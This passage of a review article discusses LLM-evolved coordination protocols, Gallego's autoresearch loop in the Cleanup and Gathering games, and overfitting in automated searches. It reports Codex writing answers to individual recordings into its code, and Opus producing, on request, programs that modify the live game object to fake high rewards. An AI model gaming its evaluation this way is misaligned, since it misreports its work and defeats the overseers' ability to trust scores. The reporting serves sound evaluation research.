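The proposer, Gemini 3.0 Flash, gets a description of the game and the goal, along with existing protocols and their scores. Each search runs for 200 iterations. In the first 50, the warm-up, the proposer gets the five baselines and designs a new protocol each time. In the remaining 150, it works from protocols that the search has already found.

To pick a parent, the search draws a random number for every protocol in the archive from the distribution

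Beta(1 + 3*f*, 1 + 3(1 − *f*))

and takes the protocol with the highest draw. Here *f* is the protocol's score, rescaled so that the worst in the archive has 0 and the best has 1. The best protocol usually draws a number near 1 and the worst a number near 0, but there is some overlap. If only those two competed, the worst would win about one time in 70.

The prompt also includes two protocols from outside the parent's line of descent. Half the time, Gemini's task is to make small improvements to the parent. The other half, the prompt presents all three protocols as ideas that others have already explored, and the task is to write something fundamentally different. If the new program crashes or takes longer than 20 seconds, Gemini gets up to three attempts to repair it. Every working program enters the archive, regardless of its score.

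Each candidate plays 30 full games, and its fitness is its average score. The players are ordinary programs, so one search can run about 6,000 games and call a language model only to write protocols. Colas and colleagues repeated the search five times. Kumar and colleagues could run only two games per rulebook, because every move in their game required a language model.

### A gain of a third

All five searches produced a protocol that beat every baseline. Agents using the five winning protocols found 33% more elements on average than with the strongest baseline, and the best protocol led to 37% more, or about 96 elements compared with 70. In games of 300 steps, twice as long as those in the search, the winning protocols still led to 32% more elements on average, and up to 36% more.

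Five independent successes make it unlikely that the result depends on a lucky run. Hayler and colleagues ran only one search, so they can't rule that out.

Colas and colleagues also ran five searches without refinement, in which Gemini designed every protocol from the baselines alone, as in the warm-up. The best protocol from each of the ten searches beat the strongest baseline by 21% to 38%. Each search without refinement therefore gained at least 21%, so refinement added at most about 12 percentage points on average. Most of the gain came from asking a capable model for a couple of hundred protocols and keeping the best one.

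### Keeping the schedule and scrambling the contents

An evolved protocol differs from the baselines in its network, its timing and its choice of memories, and any of these might explain the gain. To separate them, Colas and colleagues recorded who sent how many memories to whom at each step of a game. They then replayed that schedule in a new game but chose the memories at random from the sender's past.

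They did this for the 20 best and 20 worst protocols from each of five searches, 100 of each in total. They ranked the protocols on 15 games and ran the comparison on 15 others, so that lucky protocols would not distort it.

| Protocols | Original | Same schedule, random memories |
|---|---|---|
| Best 100 | 88 | 67 |
| Worst 100 | – | Almost unchanged |

With random memories, the best protocols did no better than a group that shares nothing, so their networks and schedules gave no benefit on their own. The amount of sharing didn't explain the gain either, since the number of new memories that agents received had no correlation with the score across 997 protocols. In Kumar and colleagues' game a message took up a turn, but sharing has no penalty here, so protocols have no reason to limit it for its own sake.

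Colas and colleagues conclude that *state-awareness*, meaning that the program takes account of what the agents know, causes the gain. The experiment supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the choice of memories matters. Random selection removes every kind of choice at once, including very simple ones such as sending only recent successes. Replay also separates the timing from the events, so if a protocol sent a memory right after a discovery, the replay sends one at the same step whether or not anyone has just discovered anything.

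### What the programs really do

Colas and colleagues describe several strategies in the winning programs. Programs 2, 3 and 5 divide the agents into specialised groups. Program 3 first shares mainly within groups and later between them, which resembles the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment. Program 5 scores each recipe by whether the recipient has its ingredients and by how often its result is an ingredient in other recipes.

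The published code is less sophisticated in practice. In the first 60% of the game, Program 3 reserves 16 of the 20 places for a recipient's own group and gives the other groups whatever is left. But the program never sends the same element to an agent twice, and a group has only two or three members, so each recipient has at most two new memories from its own group at any step. That leaves at least 18 places for the other groups, which can fill no more than eight, so the reservation never keeps anything out.

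Program 5 has a similar flaw. According to a comment in its code, each group should focus on recipes with its own basic element, but the code adds the same ten points to all of a recipient's recipes, which leaves their order unchanged. The order hardly matters, because the new discoveries always fit into the 20 places.

With ten agents, Programs 3 and 5 therefore follow a much simpler rule. They send every new discovery once to every agent that doesn't own it. Program 1 does nearly the same, because its 12 places for successes are also enough for all the new discoveries, but it sends some failures too. The five winners average a gain of 33% and none exceeds 37%, so these three average at least 29%.

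A person could write that rule in a few lines, but none of the baselines resembles it, because they all send random memories. The evolved protocols beat networks that ignore content, but the comparison doesn't show whether the search beats a simple hand-written rule for choosing content. Judging by the code, much of the gain would remain without the elaborate parts.

Programs 2 and 4 may be more selective because they can send the same recipe repeatedly, so they have to rank more candidates than they have places for. However, Program 4 calculates a limit on how common an element may be, which tightens from 40% of the group to 10%, but never uses it.

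Colas and colleagues found similar evidence in a statistical analysis of about 1,000 protocols. They measured how much each feature of a protocol's choices differed from random selection, and correlated the difference with the protocol's score. A preference for recent discoveries correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.64. Sending a recipe to many agents did better than tailoring the selection to each agent.

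Other correlations fit less well with the paper's suggestion that good protocols favour recipes a recipient can carry out at once. Sending recipes for elements new to the recipient had a correlation with the score of 0.17 when the recipient owned both ingredients, 0.41 when it owned one and 0.49 when it owned neither. This is probably because an agent that owns neither ingredient can borrow both of them as well as the result, while an agent that owns both can borrow only the result.

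The paper also presents Program 1's careful routing of failures as a strength, but across the protocols, this kind of routing correlated negatively with the score (−0.54). The paper also says that good protocols isolate agents first and have them share later. Isolation should make the agents' inventories more different early on, but the better protocols made them slightly more alike early and slightly more different late.

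These are only correlations, and the last two are tiny. But a reader can check all of this because the search produces a program. It would be much harder to find out which parts of an English rulebook have no effect on the agents that read it.

### Other groups and other games

Colas and colleagues then tested the five winners in settings the search had never used. The gains in these settings appear to be relative to the average baseline rather than the strongest one, though the two differed little in the original game.

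| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| 6 agents | 17% |
| 20 agents | 49% |
| Agents that choose at random | 18% |
| Language-model agents | 16% |
| Mixed group | 24% |
| Agents more strongly drawn to empowering elements | 25% |
| Agents more strongly drawn to received elements | 27% |
| Game with limited depth | 12% |
| Three starting elements | 25% |
| Different starting elements for different agents | 20% |
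| Some elements drop out | 18% |

The protocols stayed ahead in every setting, a broader success than the modest gains of the discovered CFD with new models. But their gain exceeded the original game's 33% only in the group of 20. In most of the other settings, it was between half and four fifths of that figure.

The difference between small and large groups makes sense. In a group of 20, each agent has 19 others to learn from, and by step 100 their discoveries are mixed in with 1,900 old attempts, so random sharing is more wasteful. Programs 3 and 5 still have room for all 19 new memories in their 20 places. A group of six has fewer discoveries to share, so a good protocol helps less.

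The gain was smallest in the game with limited depth, where agents can't build long chains of discoveries. Early discoveries lead to fewer later ones there, so hearing about them quickly is probably worth less.

The result with language models is encouraging, because the search had used only programmed agents. However, all the language-model players were Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model that was already old at the time of the study. A stronger model might use borrowed elements better, or it might need less help because it can guess more recipes by itself. Its training data may even have included lists of recipes for this popular game. Nisioti and colleagues raised that possibility for GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not test it. When they replaced the names of the elements with random letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate on simple tasks fell from 90% to 50%, so the names helped it, through either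 general knowledge or memorized recipes.

### One program in charge of everyone

A protocol avoids the basic problem in Cat & Dog, where two players can arrive with incompatible codes. One program serves the whole group, and no member has to know how it works, so a group can mix different kinds of agents without any misunderstanding about the rules. But somebody has to run the program with access to every member's inventory and complete history. Two agents from different companies that meet without a common platform can't use it.

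The members also can't refuse to share. That doesn't hurt them in a game where everyone wants the same thing, but people and companies often have reasons to keep a discovery to themselves. Colas and colleagues suggest that a real platform could protect privacy by routing information according to what people know rather than who they are. They leave open whether a search could find good protocols that have access to only part of what the agents know.

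They hope that such protocols will eventually help groups of people, but no people have used one yet. The simulated agents' preference for empowering elements is based on data from human players, but their social behaviour is not, because the people in Brändle and colleagues' data played alone. The researchers themselves chose the 50% chance of concentrating on received elements and the limit of 20 memories. They report a test with agents that attend more to what they receive, but none with agents that attend less, even though a person who gets 20 tips before every move might well ignore most of them.

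## A coding agent that redesigns how cooperative policies are written

In Gallego's experiments, one program chooses every agent's moves, whereas Colas and colleagues' programs choose what each agent hears and let the agents choose their own moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the program, and a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly redesigns the system that model works in. Researchers call letting a coding agent run a search loop without supervision *autoresearch*, after an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

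### Two games about apples

Both games take place on a grid and last 1,000 steps. In Gathering, four agents earn a point for each apple they collect, and a collected apple grows back after 25 steps. An agent can also fire a beam at a rival, and two hits remove the rival for 25 steps. Shooting wastes time, so the group does best if nobody shoots.

Cleanup is harder. Ten agents share an orchard and a river that slowly fills with waste, and apples grow back only while the river is clean enough. An agent loses one point each time it fires its cleaning beam, and the apples that grow as a result go to whoever is in the orchard, usually another agent. Agents can also fire a penalty beam. The agent that fires it loses one point, and the agent it hits loses 50 points and is removed for 25 steps.

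Gallego scored the group in two ways. If *R*<sub>i</sub> is the total reward of agent *i* over the game, *efficiency* is

*U* = (*R*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub> + … + *R*<sub>n</sub>) / 1,000

or the whole group's reward per step. The other objective, *maximin*, is the smallest of the *R*<sub>i</sub>, the return of the worst-off agent. It follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a just arrangement does as much as possible for whoever has least.

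### The hand-designed system

The starting point was a system that Gallego (2026) had published two months earlier, in March, in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. A language model reads a description of the game and writes a Python function that takes the state of the game and an agent's number and returns that agent's next action. Every agent runs the same function. The system checks the code for forbidden operations, tries it for 50 steps, and then plays full games from five random seeds. The model gets its code back with the results and writes an improved version, three times in all.

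The March experiments tested what those results should contain. When Gemini received only the average reward, its Cleanup programs reached an efficiency of 1.79. Efficiency rose to 2.75 when it also received measures of equality, of how late in the game agents were still finding apples, and of how rarely they shot each other. Gallego's explanation is that a low reward in Cleanup can mean either that too few agents are cleaning, so the apples run out, or that too many are, so the group loses more reward by cleaning than it gains. The reward can be the same in both cases, but apples run out early only in the first, while the second shows up as inequality between cleaners and collectors. The extra measures made almost no difference in Gathering, where a low reward doesn't have this ambiguity.

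### The outer agent

The May experiments put Opus in charge of this system. Each round goes as follows.

1. Opus reads the system's source code and the scores of earlier rounds.
2. It edits any of four things: the instructions to the model that writes the programs, the feedback the model gets, the library of helper functions its programs can call, and settings such as the number of revisions.
3. The inner model, Gemini or Sonnet, writes and revises a program under the edited system, and the simulator scores it.
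4. If the score beats the best so far, the edit stays. Otherwise the system goes back to its previous state.

The edits were mostly short pieces of practical advice. In one Cleanup run, Opus added a warning, shown once efficiency reaches 2.5, for the inner model to copy its current program and change at most one small thing. In another, Opus wrote a helper that divides the orchard into horizontal bands, one per agent, so that the collectors don't all go for the same apple.

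Over 12 runs, the system completed 100 evaluations in about 62 hours. Opus kept 47 edits and dropped 46, and the remaining evaluations measured unedited systems. Eleven of the dropped edits failed because the inner model kept revising a program that already worked and spoiled it. Another eight contained so much advice that the programs got worse.

The parts seem to depend on one another. When Opus recommended taking turns but supplied no helper functions, the resulting programs mentioned rotation but failed to carry it out. Helpers that the instructions didn't mention often went unused.

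### Who cleans when

The best-known product of the search is a rule for sharing the cleaning in Cleanup. Opus wrote it into the instructions, and the inner model copied it almost unchanged:

(agent_id + step // *T*) % *n*

Here *n* is the number of agents and *T* is the length of a shift. The operator // divides and drops the remainder, and % gives the remainder. An agent cleans when its result is below the number of cleaners wanted.

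Suppose there are four agents, numbered 0 to 3, with five-step shifts and one cleaner at a time. The agent whose result is 0 cleans. At step 12, the shift number is 12 // 5 = 2, so agent 2 gets (2 + 2) % 4 = 0 and goes to the river.

| Steps | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Agent 0 |
| 5–9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Agent 3 |
| 10–14 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Agent 2 |
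| 15–19 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Agent 1 |

At step 20 it is agent 0's turn again. There is always exactly one cleaner, everybody cleans equally often, and nobody has to send a message or watch the others. The agents use their numbers to break the tie that the players in Brittle Bridge could not.

Gemini's best program uses 50-step shifts with three cleaners at a time, the agents with results 1, 4 and 8. Each cleans its own third of the river. A game has 20 shifts, and every agent cleans in six of them.

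When Opus aimed for efficiency instead, Gemini's best program permanently assigned cleaning to the lowest-numbered agents. Agents 0 and 1 clean when the river is nearly clear, and more join in numerical order as waste builds up. This saves walking back and forth, but the permanent cleaners collect fewer apples so that everyone else can collect more.

### Twelve runs, two objectives

Eight of the 12 runs were on Cleanup, two for each combination of inner model and objective. The table shows the averages, along with those for the hand-designed system and the prompt optimiser GEPA.

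| Cleanup | Gemini, efficiency | Gemini, worst-off | Sonnet, efficiency | Sonnet, worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed system | 1.93 | −159 | 0.86 | −151 |
| GEPA, for efficiency | 1.34 | −149 | 1.04 | −164 |
| GEPA, for the worst-off | 1.76 | 143 | −0.63 | −147 |
| Opus, for efficiency | 3.20 | −211 | 3.12 | −196 |
| Opus, for the worst-off | 3.16 | 290 | 2.57 | 179 |

An efficiency of 3.20 means that Gemini's ten agents earned 3,200 points, or 320 each on average. Yet the worst-off agent lost 211 points, more than under the hand-designed system. When Opus optimized for the worst-off agent's score, the average fell only to 316, and the worst-off agent earned 290. So with Gemini, nearly all of the inequality could be avoided by giving up about 1% of the output. With Sonnet, the loss was about 18%, probably because Sonnet had more trouble turning advice about rotation into working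 code.

All four runs that aimed to improve the worst-off agent's outcome produced an explicit fairness rule, and none of the four that aimed at efficiency did. Three of the rules were rotations. The fourth, from a run with Sonnet, sends all ten agents to clean when waste covers more than 22% of the river and back to the orchard when it falls below 8%. This rule did slightly better for the worst-off agent than Sonnet's rotation, so taking turns is not the only good solution.

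In Gathering, aiming for efficiency was enough to produce nearly equal returns. No agent has to do work that earns it no reward, so keeping agents out of each other's way also tends to give them similar returns. The programs assigned each agent the part of the map it could reach first and had it wait beside apples about to grow back. Gallego saw no need for separate runs aimed at helping the worst-off agents.

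The dependence on the objective is the project's most useful result, since it shows how much a designer decides by choosing the score. Gallego's further claim, that Opus worked out the link between rotation and fairness from the scores alone, is harder to accept, because Opus's own instructions name the objective for the run and define it, with a reference to Rawls. The instructions never mention taking turns, and they list the same possible edits for both objectives, but Opus knew from the start that it had to help the worst-off agent. In a peaceful group, cleaning is the only action that loses an agent a point, so it would not have been hard to infer that the agents should share the cleaning.

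The instructions contributed more to other discoveries. They suggest writing functions that count waste, and all eight Cleanup runs produced such functions. They also suggest dividing the map into territories by distance, as the Gathering programs do. Programs from the March system had already done this without an outer agent.

Human players also solve the game by taking turns. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 120 people play a similar version in groups of five. When players could tell one another apart and see how much each had cleaned, they took turns at the river, and groups that took turns more earned more. When everyone looked the same, players cleaned less and earned less.

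Separately trained agents that were also rewarded for maintaining a good reputation behaved the same way. Neither kind of group had a common program for when to clean. Hughes and colleagues suggest that players learned to treat a cleaner leaving the river as a sign that the apples would soon run out unless someone else went. Gallego's formula works without a cue, but every agent must use the same numbering and the same clock.

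### How strong was the comparison?

Gallego describes the starting configuration as deliberately weak, and the size of the gain depends on which measurement of it is the baseline. In the May experiments, the hand-designed system averaged 1.93 with Gemini, so Opus improved it by about two thirds. In the March experiments, the same design with the full set of measures averaged 2.75, which makes the improvement only 16%.

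The maps or the models' settings may have differed between the two papers. Chance could also account for part of the difference, because individual March scores ranged from 1.44 to 3.49. Sonnet's gain is large either way, since its March average was 1.37. Opus also made the results much steadier, with all four efficiency runs ending between 3.1 and 3.25.

The Gathering figures have a similar problem. Efficiency rose from 2.04 to 2.49 with Gemini and from 0.03 to 2.52 with Sonnet. But an efficiency of 0.03 means that four agents together earned about 30 points in 1,000 steps. A program that scores this low is broken, so most of the gain must have come from repairing it.

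There was also no serious hand-written program for comparison. The one in the March paper always walks to the nearest apple and never cleans, and it scores 0.10 in Cleanup. Someone who understood the game could have added a cleaning rota in a line or two of code.

GEPA is a better comparison because it also searches automatically, and Gallego gave it a matched computing budget. GEPA can change only the prompt. It did worse than Opus in every condition, and by a wide margin in Cleanup. In Gathering, it reached 2.08 with Gemini and 1.20 with Sonnet.

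With Gemini in Cleanup, GEPA optimised for efficiency but ended up below the unoptimised system, which suggests that something besides its inability to edit feedback and helper functions held it back. In the March comparison, GEPA rewrote the prompt instead of having the model revise its program, and the model proposing new prompts saw only the reward. That model was also Gemini, whereas the later search used Opus. If the May comparison kept that arrangement, GEPA lacked three advantages besides the wider choice of edits. A cleaner test would have Opus run the same loop with permission to edit only the prompt.

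### A smaller inner model

Gallego also used Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller open model, to write the programs. Under the hand-designed system, its Cleanup efficiency was −10 because ten agents fired the cleaning beam at every step and never picked an apple.

Gemma's programs reached an efficiency of 0.87 when Opus aimed for efficiency. They reached 1.71, nearly twice as much, when Opus aimed for fairness by trying to raise the earnings of the worst-off agent, which earned 137. Gallego suggests that weaker models benefit from the structure that fairness imposes, because a rota is easy to write and keeps the river clean.

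This rests on one run per objective, and the other results show no clear pattern. GEPA with Gemini also produced more output when aiming for the worst-off (1.76 versus 1.34), although Gemini is a strong model. With Sonnet, aiming for the worst-off lowered output under both methods. In Gathering, Gemma reached 2.44, nearly matching the larger models, so Opus could make up for a weak programmer when the task was simple enough.

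### The seeds behind the final scores

The seeds used to score an edit are held out from the inner model, which doesn't tune its program on them, but the search uses those scores to choose which edits to keep. Gallego's final results match the scores of the surviving edits in the record of each run, so they appear to be the same scores used for selection. Any increase in score was enough for an edit to survive, even if it was due to chance.

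Two other autoresearch projects from 2026 give an idea of how much it can matter to keep some data back until the search is over. In one, *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026), agents wrote software that matches rough transcripts of Quran recitation to the right verses. When the agents were scored on recordings they could see, OpenAI's Codex wrote the answers to individual recordings into its code in all three runs. The memorising stopped after the researchers hid the answers and set some recordings aside, but two of Codex's runs still had an error of about 0.008 on the recordings used in the search and 0.08 or more on the others. Even so, Codex's method for finding and dividing the verses was the most accurate on the new recordings.

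In the other project, *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a coding agent looked for better ways to combine forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. On the data used in the search, three runs had errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower than those of a simple average of the forecasts. On later data, which Shin collected only after the search had ended, the first two still did better than the average, by 5% and 19%, but the third did 9% worse.

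Gallego's efficiency gains are probably not due to luck of this kind. They appeared in every run, and the average over all the programs the inner model wrote in a round, good and bad, also rose to between 2.5 and 3.0.

The figures for the worst-off agent are less reliable because they depend on whichever agent happens to do worst. In one run with Gemini, the same configuration scored 295 on one set of seeds and 100 on another. Opus responded by raising the number of seeds from five to 12, but the 290 in the table may still be too high. Rerunning each finished system with new programs and new seeds would show by how much, if at all.

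A program could also get a high score by cheating. Each program receives the live game as a Python object, and the safety check in the March system could not distinguish code that read the object from code that changed it. When Gallego asked Opus for programs that exploit this, it produced five. One moved its agent straight onto the apples and raised its reward from 104 to 1,000. Gallego looked for such tricks in the final systems from all 12 runs and found none.

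### One program for every agent

Cleanup is a dilemma because each agent would rather let the others clean. In Gallego's experiments, the agents can't make that choice because a single program with a view of the whole map moves all ten. The search therefore solved a problem closer to drawing up a work schedule than to getting self-interested agents to cooperate.

The outcome can be very different when the programs vary. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small language models write thousands of strategies for simpler games with the same kind of conflict. They asked for some strategies that put the group first and others that put the player first, mixed them in a population of 512, and let players copy whoever was earning more. In larger groups, the selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up with little.

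A rota alone does not protect against this. An agent that skips its shift avoids the burden of cleaning and loses only a small part of the apples that its work would have produced. The others could fire the penalty beam at it, but the instructions Opus wrote forbid any use of the beam. That is good advice when every agent runs the same code, since there is never anyone to punish.

Even willing partners could fail to coordinate. The formula adds the shift number to the agent's number, but subtracting it would be just as fair and would run the rota in the opposite order. If agents 0 and 1 add while agents 2 and 3 subtract in the four-agent example, nobody cleans during steps 5 to 9, and two agents clean during steps 15 to 19. The direction of the rota is an arbitrary convention, like the light code in Cat & Dog, and the search did not test whether a partner would share it. Gallego lists groups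 whose members run different code as future work.

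## How discovered conventions overfit to their training partners

The direction of Gallego's rota does no harm as long as every agent runs the same program. It matters once a partner runs a different one, and the search score does not reflect this. A rule can overfit to whatever the search tested it on, and for a convention the training partners matter most. Cat & Dog is simple enough that we can calculate how misleading those partners can be.

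### When a search keeps the light code

Suppose a search compares two definitions. One forbids light codes, so every program removes the wall and scores 5. The other allows them, so each program keeps its existing light code. A share *p* of the training programs takes a lit bulb to mean cat, and the rest take it to mean dog.

Two programs drawn at random agree if both use the cat code, which has probability *p*², or both use the dog code, which has probability (1 − *p*)². They earn 10 when they agree and lose 10 when they don't, so their average score is

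10[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] − 10[2*p*(1 − *p*)] = 10(2*p* − 1)²

This is more than 5 when *p* is above about 0.85, or below about 0.15, when nearly all the programs share the dog code. The upper threshold is higher than the three quarters calculated earlier because Alice had already settled on a code in that case, while here both players' codes vary.

Now pair the training programs with outsiders, of whom a share *r* uses the cat code. The average becomes

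10(2*p* − 1)(2*r* − 1)

With *p* = 0.95, the light codes score 8.1 in training, so the search keeps the definition that allows them. The same programs average 0 with outsiders if half of them use the cat code, and −8.1 if only 5% do.

| Share of training programs with the cat code | Score in training | Outsiders, *r* = 0.5 | Outsiders, *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 0 | −5.4 |
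| 0.90 | 6.4 | 0 | −7.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.1 | 0 | −8.1 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 0 | −9 |

When the training programs are more alike, the light codes look better but lose more with outsiders who have the opposite habit. These outsiders may follow the same definition and still keep their own code, because the definition allows a light code without specifying which one.

### The gap in real programs

The programs that Hayler and colleagues collected without a CFD show this pattern in Cat & Dog.

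| Model | Self-play | Same-model cross-play | Cross-model cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 agree best with themselves but do worst with the other models, probably because they have settled on opposite codes. If so, they would lose 10 whenever they were paired. If they also broke even with the other three models, each would average −2.5, which is close to what both scored.

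The same-model figures are rough because each comes from only three pairs of programs. Under the formula above, a large sample can't average less than 0, so the negative scores for DeepSeek and Claude are probably due to chance. If a model's programs were evenly split between the codes, all three pairs would clash one time in eight.

Gemini's programs also score 100 with one another in Ad-Hoc Conventions, the ten-round version, but −5.92 with programs from other models. GPT-5.2's programs fall only from 83.33 to 62.20, probably because more of them change their code after a wrong guess.

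The gap nearly disappears when outsiders share the convention. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where almost every model matches A with 1 and C with 2, Gemini's programs score 10.00 with one another and 9.71 with those of other models. Whether an arbitrary convention is overfitted therefore depends on how common it is among the partners the agent will meet, and a search with one model can't measure this.

Using Grok as the training partner probably helped the Oxford search. Grok's programs disagree often enough for removing the wall to score higher than signalling. With Gemini's programs instead, a definition that left the light codes unchanged would have scored 10, and one that made the programs remove the wall would have scored 5.

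### Models, scaffolds, games and seeds

A rule can depend too heavily on the partner model, the way the model plays, the game, or the random draws in the test. Each needs its own check, because a rule can pass one and fail another.

Prompts optimised for one model have had mixed results on others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved optimised prompts between models in 49 combinations. Performance on chess puzzles rose in 31 of them, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts taken from other models lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) reports that prompts evolved for Qwen3-8B kept much of their benefit with Gemma-4 and gpt-oss-20b, but were specific to the task for which they had evolved.

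In all three studies, the model carries out its own task, and a prompt that doesn't suit it usually lowers its accuracy a little. When models have to coordinate, a new model can also interpret a rule correctly and still lose 10 points because its partner uses a different code.

The *scaffold*, meaning the set-up that turns a language model into an agent, also affects which mistakes a rule has to prevent. In Hint-Guess, one player knows which of the other's cards is the target and shows a card of their own as a hint. Hayler and colleagues found that text agents did about as well as people, choosing a card that resembled the target or working out by elimination what a strange hint must mean. Code agents did badly because they matched cards by sorting them or by their position in the hand. A search that used only code agents might therefore produce a warning against sorting, which text agents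 hardly need in this game. However, the discovered CFD did carry over from code agents to Grok as a text agent.

Rewording a game can change the players' behaviour even when the rewards stay the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often. When they translated the game into German, Qwen3-14B bailed more often as Alice. Changing the rewards can be worse. The rule to contribute everything became bad advice when Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier in their public goods game.

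Random draws are the easiest of these to underestimate. Suppose 70% of the programs Grok could write used the cat code, so that light codes were really worth 1.6. The Oxford search stored 15 programs for Cat & Dog. In about one draw in eight, at least 13 of the 15 would use the cat code. With exactly 13, the light codes would average 5.05 over all pairs of different programs, just enough to beat the wall. Every full test in the run would repeat this error because it reuses the same 15 programs.

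### The best of many noisy scores

Luck also inflates the winner's score when a search picks the best of many rules. Suppose sixteen rules are equally good and each leads to success in 60% of games. If the search tests each rule in 25 games, the measured success rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The highest of sixteen such results is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the true rate, so the winner will seem to succeed in about 77% of games. With 400 games per rule, it would seem to succeed in about 64%.

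The figure of 1.77 comes from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026). For the best of four, the figure is 1.03. The rougher formula √(2 ln *k*), mentioned earlier with the Oxford search, gives 2.35 instead of 1.77 and 1.67 instead of 1.03, so it overstates the problem when there are few candidates.

In practice, some candidates really are better than others. Let *s* be the standard deviation of their true quality and *e* that of the noise. If all the errors are independent, a candidate's true lead over the average of its batch is, on average, only the fraction

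*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

of its measured lead. If true quality varies by 5 points and the noise by 10, the fraction is 25 / 125, or one fifth. A rule that tests 20 points above average is then really about 4 points better. When Hu and Tang tested candidates on 16 questions each, the winner's lead on new questions was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

They then had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems. When this process used the same 16 questions every time to choose between versions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on new ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

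The prompt optimiser GEPA had the same problem. With 16 validation questions, it appeared to gain 38.8 points at sorting questions but gained only 19.2, and it appeared to gain 18.8 points on bank requests but gained only 1.2. The apparent gains come from the scores GEPA uses to select prompts, whereas Agrawal and colleagues measured their published gains on separate test questions.

The noise distorted the reported gains more than it harmed GEPA's choice of prompts. GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 validation questions as with 256, partly because the shorter tests let it try many more candidates. On one task, more questions did help the simpler loops, raising the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points.

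Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't help over whole runs. When the loop chose a candidate on half of its 16 questions and confirmed it on the other half, the final result was 1.6 points worse on average, which could be chance. A strict significance test rejected so many good changes that it lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement in sorting questions.

Scoring the starting version and a late version on 64 questions that the search had never used removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took about a tenth of the search's evaluation budget. The remaining error is still as large as many of the gains a search might report.

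The lesson from Hu and Tang also applies to a search like that of Kumar and colleagues, which chose rulebooks by two games each and counted those games in the winner's final score. Hu and Tang did not test agents that play games, where random play adds more noise. Scoring the winner on new games would correct for luck but not for unrepresentative partners. Even a million games with Gemini's programs would still put the value of its light code at 10, only more precisely.

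### Overfitting when nothing is random

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) shows overfitting to the games themselves. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used AlphaEvolve to improve algorithms for games such as simplified poker. These algorithms look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. They don't produce conventions for cooperating with strangers, so they are only indirect evidence about coordination. But the researchers could compute every score exactly, which is rarely possible with language-model agents, so luck in the scores can't explain the overfitting.

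AlphaEvolve scored algorithms by their *exploitability*, the average amount a player could still gain by switching to the best reply, and tried to lower it in four training games. In 15 of 18 games, including games the search had not used, one of the resulting algorithms, VAD-CFR, was the least exploitable of those compared.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the program to find out which ones mattered. A mechanism that tracked how much the algorithm's estimates fluctuated was mostly tuned to the training games. Removing it made the result about seven times as exploitable on those games, but only about 7% more exploitable on the test games. A rule that ignored the first 500 rounds when averaging strategies was essential in both sets of games, and removing it made the result about 100 times as exploitable on the test games.

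A simplified version with only three main components was about six times as exploitable as the original on the training games but about a quarter less exploitable on the test games. Simplifying a second discovery, for an algorithm that builds up a collection of strategies, also improved its performance on the test games by about 13%.

A search based only on training scores would have rejected the simplified VAD-CFR, even though it generalised better. However, the gain on the test games is modest, and the researchers appear to have looked at the test scores when deciding what to keep, so those games were no longer fully unseen. The test set also included larger versions of the training games, and all the results come from one search run.

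Simplifying is a promising remedy for overfitting in programs with many parts, such as the sharing protocols of Colas and colleagues, which contain some code that has no effect. It protects less against an arbitrary convention such as "light on means cat", which is only four words long and can't be simplified without removing the convention itself.

### Fixed opponents and growing pools

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a search always uses the same opponents. The researchers used language models to evolve programs for a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three boats. The programs played five opponents during the search, and the researchers held back five others for testing.

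When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the programs, those from ShinkaEvolve, an existing system, won 78.0% of their games against familiar opponents and 34.2% against new ones. The researchers' system, FAMOU, added each new champion to the pool of opponents and gave more weight to whichever opponent the champion did worst against. Its programs won 74.3% of their games against familiar opponents and 61.7% against new ones.

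The comparison gave each method the same number of search steps, but FAMOU used more computing because it also ran longer tests. Those tests may have mattered more than the growing pool. In early trials, scores from three games per opponent had almost no correlation (0.11) with scores from 20 to 40 games. When the researchers switched off one feature at a time, removing the longer tests did the most harm, though they ran each variant only once.

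Adding old champions to a competitive game forces later programs to deal with the champions' tricks. This doesn't transfer directly to coordination. An old champion in a cooperative game already follows the winning convention, so adding it as a partner can reinforce that convention.

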